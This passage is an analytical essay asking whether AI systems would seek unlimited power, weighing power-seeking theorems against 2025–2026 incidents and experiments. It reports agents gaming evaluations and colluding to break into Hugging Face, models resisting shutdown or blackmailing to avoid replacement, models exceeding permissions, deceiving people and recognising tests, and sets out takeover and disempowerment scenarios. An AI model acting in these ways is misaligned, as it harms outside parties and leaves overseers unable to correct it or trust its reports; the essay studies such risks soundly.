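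Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an unknown agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. If nine outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, its expected utility is 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second, so it should choose the first. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, its expected utility is 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second, so it should choose the second. The better position therefore depends on whether the agent needs to avoid the few outcomes it dislikes or bring about the few it likes.

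The ranking problem does not arise for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could serve its goals better, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI that could overwhelm everyone than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet life.

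An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without taking anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so readily that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, at least some of one agent's power must come from reducing another's.

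### How much power an agent would seek

Turner's theorem is about how many goals favour having more options, not how strongly they favour it. Suppose a robot can choose an end state from either a set of 20 or a separate set of 1,000. If all the rewards come from the same distribution, the best state is in the larger set 1,000 times in 1,020, or 98 per cent of the time. Whether the robot would take risks to reach the larger set depends on the distribution.

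If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 20 averages 0.952 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. A robot with these average values would accept at most about a 5 per cent risk of ending up with nothing to reach the larger set. Rewards could instead have no upper limit and follow an exponential distribution, in which higher rewards are steadily rarer. With an average reward of 1, the best of 20 then averages about 3.6 and the best of 1,000 about 7.5, so the robot would accept a risk of up to 52 per cent. The vote is the same in both cases because it depends only on which state has the highest reward, not on how much higher that reward is.

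Tarsney makes almost no quantitative claims, because they would require assumptions about where an agent's goals come from. He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. He adds that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. He is right, but he does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so his theorems cannot establish that the chance is 50 per cent.

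The theorems give good reason to expect that many agents would take extra power if they gave up nothing to get it. They do not support the prediction that most agents would want power without limit, or would risk much to get it. In the Bit Universe, an agent that wants as many 1s as possible uses up everything the people have, while an agent that wants only ten does not need to take any of it. Developers could learn which of the two they were building only from evidence about how training shapes a system's goals.

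## Evidence from the behaviour of AI systems

Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a sales report, but the agent has no access to the sales figures. It might guess a colleague's password to finish the job. If it learned that a newer system was about to replace it, it might try to prevent that. Or it might finish the report and keep gathering passwords, money and computing time that it didn't need for any report. All three would alarm the company, but only the last would be a sign of unlimited ambition. Investigators have documented many cases like the first, the most serious of them in 2026. Experimenters have also got models to protect themselves or their goals, usually in invented situations. Evidence of AI systems gathering resources for the sake of having them is much harder to find.

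### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Each had to use one particular weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness did not lead to the flag, which the test's designers had not realised. Over the next few days many agents found a way to communicate with one another, and a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

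Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

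Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them fool this scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

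Each agent did all this for a goal that one passing mark would have satisfied. Bostrom's machine with 32 paperclips also uses far more than its goal seems to require, because it can never be sure that it has succeeded. The agents had a more ordinary doubt, but it still led them to attack another company's servers because they thought they would otherwise fail.

The agents also gained a good deal of power, including administrator control of an internal OpenAI system and the use of computing space that a customer of another company had rented. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, but most were about making the cheating look legitimate. It had hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the agents' own target programs. When its helpers found no sign of this, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its run may simply have been about to end.

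The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers, and they relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read most of the material. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. Nobody could therefore see whether they would have stopped by themselves once they had passed, which is the biggest gap in the evidence about ambition.

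### Claude and the open internet

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported similar behaviour on a smaller scale. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

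Anthropic described this as recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no evidence of goals beyond the task in any of the four incidents. Some of the models tried to stop working, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems only after failing to abort its exercise.

Mythos 5 also sought money for a small purchase it needed to make to open an account. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find some cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free service and carried on with the exercise. Its search for money was dishonest, and it was the kind of resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted. But Mythos 5 apparently sought only enough for one purchase, whereas a model that valued money for its own sake would have had a reason to keep looking.

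Anthropic was judging its own product, and it had already had to correct an earlier explanation. In July it said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but by September it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Wijk and colleagues inferred the Hugging Face agents' motive partly from the agents' written reasoning, so their conclusion calls for similar caution, although the work that the agents assigned to one another is further evidence of that motive.

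In a separate exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Manipulating someone is a way of gaining influence, but one developer's approval would not amount to lasting power, and the model's task was to find a flag.

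These were all hacking exercises, in which developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and asked for an attack. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder but more ordinary. On real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or permission. It also got past the limits of its own web-browsing tool. Anthropic called the effects minimal and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). These cases suggest that the habit of going around obstacles instead of reporting them extends beyond hacking exercises.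 They give no reason to think that Claude wanted anything from the websites after it had finished.

### Models that resist replacement

The best-known experiments on self-protection gave a model access to the email of an invented company, where it read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96 per cent of tests, according to The Jerusalem Post, and models from other developers behaved similarly. The models were most likely to do so when they faced replacement or when their assigned goals conflicted with the company's.

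An obvious objection is that the experimenters gave the model both the threat and the means of blackmail, and the model supplied the expected ending to the story. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a related explanation from Anthropic, which traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, and says newer models no longer behave this way. If so, the experiment is poor evidence that any capable agent will conclude on its own that it should survive. But a model that learned this behaviour from stories could still blackmail a real person.

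Role-play does not explain everything either. In the original study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4's responses by whether the model had described its situation as real or as a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the first group and 6.5 per cent of the second. If the model had only been acting out a story, the rate should have been at least as high in the second group. However, the comparison is not a clean experiment, because the model may have been more likely to mention a test in runs where it had already become cautious.

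In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, even when told not to interfere with it. The highest rate for any combination of model and prompt wording was 97 per cent of runs.

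The main objection is that the models had received two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which took priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this on an earlier version of the experiment. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the rate of resistance depended on how clearly they gave the instruction and on whether the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. These models therefore seem to have resisted shutdown mostly because it interrupted their work, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect of an agent with a small goal, and there is little sign of an interest in surviving after the last problem.

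Models have also protected something other than themselves. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic found models acting against a user's instructions to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. The researchers were looking for concrete examples of failures that people had discussed only in the abstract, so the cases show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

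Some of the Hugging Face agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might teach the others how to cheat. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. Many of the volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the correct flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, reasoning that the newcomer could take over. Its project therefore outlasted its own part in it, which an observer who looked only for self-preservation would have missed.

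Persistence within one long task is easier to measure. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some additional software, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but every model drifted to some extent. Because the experimenters had assigned the goal, keeping to it was mostly good behaviour. It would be worrying if a model carried a goal of its own from one task to the next, but this experiment was not designed to look for that.

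### Gathering more than the task needs

In experiments where models have sought resources on a larger scale, they have usually been given a goal that more resources always advance. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues report cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Anthropic mentions a business evaluation in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. These results support the claim that capable systems find similar means to an end, and the second also shows that a system can override its stated principles to reach its goal. But the aim of making ever more money came from the instructions, just as the endless demand of Omohundro's chess robot came from its goal.

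METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including incidents that the companies had reported privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they "routinely" deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR also thought that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the ability to keep a large one hidden from an active investigation. As of June, however, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later was far larger than most earlier incidents, but its apparent motive does not contradict METR's statement.

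No experiment or incident from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an AI system acquiring resources without end for its own purposes. One reason may be that hardly anyone has run the right test. Most experiments obstruct an agent before it has finished its task, and agents with limited goals and agents with unlimited goals will both try to get past the obstacle. They should behave differently after the task is finished.

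A better experiment would give an agent a job with a clear end, such as sorting 1,000 invoices, and more computing time than the job requires. The instructions would not mention survival or tell the agent to maximise anything. After the agent finished, the experimenters would watch whether it claimed more computing time, then vary how much was on offer and how much effort it took to get. If the agent's demand levelled off a little above what the job needed, that would suggest a satiable preference, with the excess perhaps used for extra checks. If the agent took all the time available and worked harder as the amount on offer grew, that would be the first real evidence of open-ended acquisition. The experimenters could then give it an unrelated job to see whether it had saved anything for later.

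Even a reassuring result would apply only to the amounts offered, because a slight dislike of extra work could hide a small, open-ended preference for more until the prize was very large. Records of real use could help, because agents in real use have far more opportunities than a laboratory can offer. After the first security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet. A similar search could look for agents that kept acquiring access, money or computing time after finishing their work.

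### What the tests could be missing

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The two possible reasons are that training improved and that the newer models notice when they are being tested, and it is hard to tell which is right from test results alone. Suppose a model recognises no tests and misbehaves in 40 per cent of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in situations it takes to be real, but recognises three tests in four and never misbehaves in those, the measured rate falls to 10 per cent, even though the successor would be just as dangerous in use.

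The error can also go the other way. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, and they may have acted as they did because they thought nobody could get hurt. It is therefore hard to tell whether 30 per cent overestimates or underestimates how often they would take such actions on the real internet. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree.

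Training could also change models' goals. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers told an experimental model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, and then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do these things, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The researchers chose tasks that they knew the model could cheat on, so the study does not show how often this happens in normal training. But although the tasks all had an end, what the model learned from them spread well beyond programming. If developers train future models on projects that last for months, nobody can safely assume that those models' goals will end with the project.

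Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

Outside checks on such arguments are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR and called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Such a review can test a company's reasoning, but it cannot show how the models behave when nobody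 is testing them. A model with open-ended preferences might behave well in every test while a takeover was unlikely to succeed, then attempt one later if its chances improved.

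## Which risk claims need unlimited ambition and which do not

Many warnings about AI describe a machine that wants ever more, but some of them would be just as strong if it didn't. One can test an argument by replacing the AI that "wants without limit" with one that "wants a limited amount" or "cares only about this task", leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

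An AI running a bank might steal from customers even if its ambitions were limited, but the claim that it would empty every account mostly depends on it wanting as much money as possible. An AI that wanted only £1 million might steal it, but most customers would keep their savings. An AI that cared only about making today's payments might steal nothing, or it might take money from the accounts if it was short of cash this afternoon.

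The conclusion of an argument that fails this test may still be true, and a better argument may support it. An argument that passes may be bad for other reasons, but anyone who rejects it will need an objection other than the claim that machines don't have to be greedy.

### An argument in six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The short names in the table come from Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

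| Premise | What it claims | Probability | If the AI's wants are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Developers will be able to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand power | 65% | Unchanged |
| Incentives | They will have strong reasons to do so | 80% | Almost unchanged |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Weaker |
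| Power seeking | Some unsafe AIs will seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | Weaker |
| Disempowerment | Nearly all people will permanently lose power as a result | 40% | Much weaker |
| Catastrophe | This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Almost unchanged |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

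The possibility and incentives premises concern what developers can build and what customers will pay for. An AI with a modest goal could be highly capable, make plans and understand how people gain power. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so both premises are harder to doubt than they were in 2021. Limiting what AIs want might make them a little less useful for long projects.

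The difficulty of alignment depends partly on how ambitious an AI is, since an AI with short time horizons and satiable preferences has fewer reasons to seek power. But developers might not be able to choose such goals. Carlsmith uses the example of an AI that is trained to find the exit of a maze but learns to look for the green arrow that always marked the exit in training. A developer who can't control which of these goals the AI learns may not be able to control how much it wants either. Carlsmith thinks, however, that a short time horizon may be easier to train and check than most other features of a goal.

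The premise about power-seeking concerns the total damage from all unsafe systems, so a million AIs with small ambitions could reach a trillion dollars (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) if each did $1 million of damage. Sceptics often reply that most people have no great desire for power, so intelligent machines need not have one. Carlsmith answers that hardly anyone sets out to found a billion-dollar company, yet most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People with ordinary wants take power when it is easy to get. But picking up the cheque hurts nobody, and fewer people would cross the street if it meant ruining a stranger. The example is good evidence that power is useful to almost everyone, but much weaker evidence that an agent with modest ambitions would do harm to get it.

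Disempowerment is the most sensitive of the six to this test, because the loss has to be permanent. An AI that needed every data centre on Earth for a week might do terrible damage, but it would have no use for them afterwards. Carlsmith notes that agents with short-term goals are more likely to give up power once they are done with it. How long the AI's goal lasts matters more here than how much the AI wants, since an AI that wanted to guard one museum forever might never hand power back.

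The last premise is mainly about value. If people permanently lose control of their future, it matters little to them whether the AI wanted a planet or a galaxy.

If limiting AIs' wants halved the probabilities of alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment, the total probability would fall to an eighth, from about 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The halving is only an illustration, but moderate changes to several premises can greatly change the result. Carlsmith's argument is weaker without unlimited ambition but doesn't fail, which fits his stated aim of avoiding reliance on models of utility maximisation.

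### All the matter, or only the Earth

The claim that an AI would use all the matter within its reach depends more on unlimited ambition than any other risk claim does. It fails under both substitutions, except for an AI that seeks endless certainty, like the machine with 32 paperclips. The claim therefore assumes that the AI always values more resources above whatever it gives up to get them. Even a slight dislike of side effects might make that assumption false.

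An AI could kill everyone without wanting unlimited resources. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Suppose an AI covered deserts and sea floors with fusion-powered computers that gave off half as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, or about 3,000 times as much as people produce now. Because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, the Earth would warm by roughly 27 °C, even before counting the further warming from extra water vapour. Few people, if any, would survive that for long. The AI could cause this while wanting no more than about one six-billionth of the sun's power output.

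The claim that humans could die as a side effect of an AI's projects assumes that the AI gives little weight to people and that its demands are large relative to the Earth, but not that they are infinite. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that human activity is causing a mass extinction of other species that nobody intended. A farmer who clears a forest, for example, usually only wants a field.

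The heat scenario also assumes that nobody can stop the project. People would notice the heat long before it killed them, so the AI would have to be powerful enough to ignore or defeat them. An AI that cared about people even slightly could put its computers in orbit instead. If people did try to interfere, the AI might harm them on purpose to protect its plans, so their deaths might no longer be a side effect.

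It is harder to argue that an AI would leave people nothing. If a single AI wanted 90 per cent of the world's farmland, billions of people might starve, but the survivors would still have the rest. To take everything, the AI would have to want what was left as well, and care too little about people to leave them even a tiny share.

However, several AIs with modest ambitions could take everything between them. A thousand AIs that each wanted a thousandth of the world's land would leave none. An AI might also take things it can't use. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock up ramps that were of no direct use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to get over their defences.

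In a game like this, one side's gain is the other's loss, but people and AIs could agree to share. Carlsmith briefly considers such arrangements for cases where people can't undo an AI's gains or would lose too much by trying. He doubts they would last if the AI had long-term goals, because it would have reasons and opportunities to keep increasing its power. This reason for doubt is much weaker if the AI already has as much as it wants.

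### Modest wants and the fear of shutdown

Bengio and colleagues argue that "almost any goal could cause a catastrophe through instrumental goals". If they are right, giving an AI a harmless-sounding goal would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The AI could cause one through the way it fulfils that goal or through what it does to protect itself in the meantime.

Their example of a harmless-sounding goal is to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases. An AI might conclude that the best way to do this is to eliminate all life. The goal is limited, since prevalence can't fall below zero, and the plan might not need much matter. The plan is lethal because the goal leaves out nearly everything else people care about. An AI clever enough to carry out the plan would surely know that nobody wanted it to, but as Carlsmith points out, an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too.

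Self-protection is a more general worry, because an AI can't achieve much after people have switched it off. Bengio and colleagues think an AI might act with particular urgency, even without being sure of winning, if it knew that a new version was about to replace it. For example, an AI might want only to finish a ten-year calculation and think there is a 70 per cent chance that its developers will replace it first. It would then do best to try to seize control whenever its chance of success is better than 30 per cent. The amount it could gain beyond that doesn't affect the decision, because it has no use for more resources than the calculation needs.

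The argument that a modest AI could attempt a takeover does not require unlimited ambition, because its main premise is that the AI expects to lose something it values highly. The argument also applies to an AI that cares only about its task, if it would be shut down before finishing.

The developers could offer the AI a deal in which they promise to let the calculation finish. Bengio and colleagues accept that such deals are possible, but expect them to last only until the AI can take over. They argue that a superintelligent AI would have little reason to keep its promises to people who could no longer hurt it. They compare this to peace between two countries with nuclear weapons, which may hold because each could destroy the other, but is no longer secure once one of them finds a way to win without much risk.

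This argument is strong if the AI wants to make its survival as certain as possible, which is how Bengio and colleagues describe the AI. An AI content with a 95 per cent chance of survival would have no need to break a deal that gave it 96 per cent, though it could still do so for reasons other than survival.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how training with rewards might lead to a takeover. They compare the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, then grows into a grizzly strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hands. An AI's rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and an AI that understood this might realize it could always get the maximum reward by writing the numbers itself. People would try to stop it, so it would first need enough power to protect its computer, the electricity supply and the factories that make spare parts.

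This AI wants a limited amount at any one moment, since a reward can't exceed the maximum, but it wants that amount indefinitely. If it cared only about the reward for its present task, it could write one number and would then have nothing left to protect. The argument therefore needs an AI that cares about rewards in the distant future, and about the reward itself rather than something that merely went along with it in training. Carlsmith mentions simulated creatures that evolved to hide from predators in trees. Evolution had selected them for having descendants, but they became so attached to trees that, once past the age of reproduction, they would starve rather than leave them.

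The phrase "almost any goal" also covers many goals no AI will ever have, a weakness it shares with the theorems about power-seeking. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, think people on both sides of the debate should pay more attention to the goals AIs are most likely to have. But they also note that someone might deliberately build an AI to seek power, and explaining its behavior wouldn't require a theory about most goals.

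### Cheating on a task

An AI has a reason to cheat whenever a false success would score as well as a real one and take less effort. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to grasp objects using people's ratings. It got good ratings by moving its hand so that it only looked as if it was holding the object. Limiting such an AI to its task does not prevent this, because it cheats at the task itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 each needed only a passing score.

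Most cheating is an ordinary fault that developers can find and fix before it does much harm. Carlsmith describes an imaginary AI that runs an electricity grid and sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People might die, but humanity's future would not be at risk. Cheating becomes more dangerous when developers rely on AIs to make later AIs safe. Redwood Research is especially concerned about an AI that largely wants to help and could not plausibly overpower its developers, but is so keen to score well that it does sloppy safety work. Developers might then release a more powerful system after inadequate safety tests.

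A mistaken lesson from training can also look like ambition. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simulated world. It also learned to collect shields, which protected it from the monsters, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. An AI that learns to gather money or computing time because these help with its training tasks might likewise keep gathering them when they no longer help. Limited tasks could plausibly produce an unlimited want in this way, but the experiment is weak evidence that they will, because a more capable system might notice that there were no monsters and stop collecting shields.

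### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI tried to take it from them. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and have to pay them, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that ruined all its followers would die out. If AIs can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions could keep working while serving people less and less.

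In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and workers receive about 60 per cent of national output. A café's customers, for example, mostly earned their money by doing useful work for others. If AIs did that work, wages would fall, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want unless people got money some other way. A company that kept people in charge out of principle might lose its customers to one that didn't. As at Hanson's frontier, competition could produce this result regardless of what most competitors wanted.

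Governments could similarly become less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens than states funded by taxes do. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too, even if it still held elections.

People might not feel poor while this was happening. Suppose they start with 95 per cent of all income and AI-run businesses have the rest. If people's income grows by 2 per cent a year and the businesses' income grows by 20 per cent, then after 50 years people will have 2.7 times their original income but only about 0.6 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need. Films and medical advice might be almost free by then, but there would be no more land than before.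 If the businesses spent the same fraction of their income on land as people did, people could afford only about 0.6 per cent of it.

No AI in this story has to want very much. Each one could do the job it was given and then switch itself off, so the argument still holds under both substitutions. The economy has to keep growing, but competition between firms could drive that growth. People would die out only if the AI businesses also needed a lot of land or energy relative to what one planet has. If they needed little, people could have a tiny share of a huge economy and still live well.

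The argument depends most on the premise that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. The best objection is that people would still have votes and property. They could own shares in AI companies, or elect governments that taxed the companies and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that wealthy companies would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country which held back might fall behind its rivals. They also mention the English landowners who started out in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. This is a good example of owners losing influence, but many of those landowners lived comfortably for generations afterwards, so it gives less support to the fear that people who lose influence will end up with nothing.

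*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost their influence. If most voters had lost their wages, they might well interrupt that progress by electing a government that restricted AI or by rioting. Gradual change would give them time to react, but it might also make it hard to agree on when to do so.

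Kulveit and colleagues think even comfortable disempowerment would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. Whether someone judges it to be as bad as extinction depends on what they think humanity's potential is, and the same is true of Bostrom's contented world that never becomes posthuman.

### People who use AI to take power

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. In these cases the AI may want only to follow its instructions. Any ambition belongs to the person giving them, and even that can be limited. For example, a president might end a democracy just to stay in office for life, which is a small ambition compared with ruling the world.

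Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have so far needed people to staff their police and armies. Those people can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may turn against a ruler who harms the communities they come from. If machines did the watching and fighting, a few people might be able to rule without persuading anyone else to help.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 10,000 people, each of whom has an independent chance of one in a thousand of giving the plan away. The chance that it stays secret is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. If AI systems do most of the work and only 100 people have to know, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are rough, but needing many people to agree is an important protection.

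Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might need even fewer helpers. Bengio and colleagues describe how a hostile superintelligence could secretly prepare a contagious virus and release it. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and producing it could still take months or years. The delay would be the same if a person had ordered the attack. Bengio and colleagues also mention people who want superintelligent machines to replace humanity and might deliberately build one that resists being switched off.

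Claims about the misuse of AI require a person who intends harm and an AI that obeys. The most important objection is that other people will have AI too. A general planning a coup might face a government with better systems, and companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests. These defenses are more reassuring about lone criminals than about people who already run a government or an AI company, because those people may control the systems that are supposed to stop them.

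### Which remedies help with which claims

| Claim | Does it survive limited wants? | Premise that carries the weight | Best objection | Would satisfying the AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI uses all reachable matter | No, unless it seeks endless certainty | More is always worth the cost | A slight dislike of side effects could stop it | Only if no want is open-ended |
| People die as a side effect | Yes, if the project is large relative to the Earth | Nobody can stop the project | Sparing people might take little effort | Yes, if a small project is enough |
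| An AI leaves people no share | Rarely, though many AIs together might | Demand extends to the last of what people have | Slight concern for people would leave them something | Yes, if its wants leave room for people |
| A modest AI seizes control | Yes | It expects shutdown or refusal | A reliable deal could suit it better | Yes, if it trusts the offer |
| AIs deceive or cheat | Yes | False success scores as well as real success | Developers can fix most cases | Sometimes |
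| People lose influence gradually | Yes | Institutions stop needing people | Voters and owners could intervene | No |
| People use AI to seize power or cause mass harm | Yes | The AI obeys someone who intends harm | Others have AI too | No |

Satisfying an AI's wants helps most to prevent a takeover by an AI with modest ambitions. It may also reduce cheating. Redwood Research hopes it would let an AI concentrate on safety work that is hard to check, but thinks developers should first try to avoid creating unintended motives. A satisfied AI can still replace a company's accountants or fly a dictator's drones.

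Bengio and colleagues would prefer to build AI without goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. It could also check what other AIs were about to do and block any action too likely to cause harm. If it worked, it would address most of the dangers that come from an AI's own wants. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve some goal and telling it the results, so Bengio and colleagues also want security measures and laws against misuse. A machine without goals could also put people out of work if its advice was good enough.

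Most remedies for gradual disempowerment are political. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise holds that much of the work would have to happen after the technology is in use, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it.

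A remedy for one danger can make another worse. Training an AI to obey its owner completely would make it less likely to seize power for itself, but it would also remove the chance of the AI refusing an order, as a soldier can. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would keep people fed after they lost their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state economic power over its citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes, and whoever seized control of that state would then control everyone's income.
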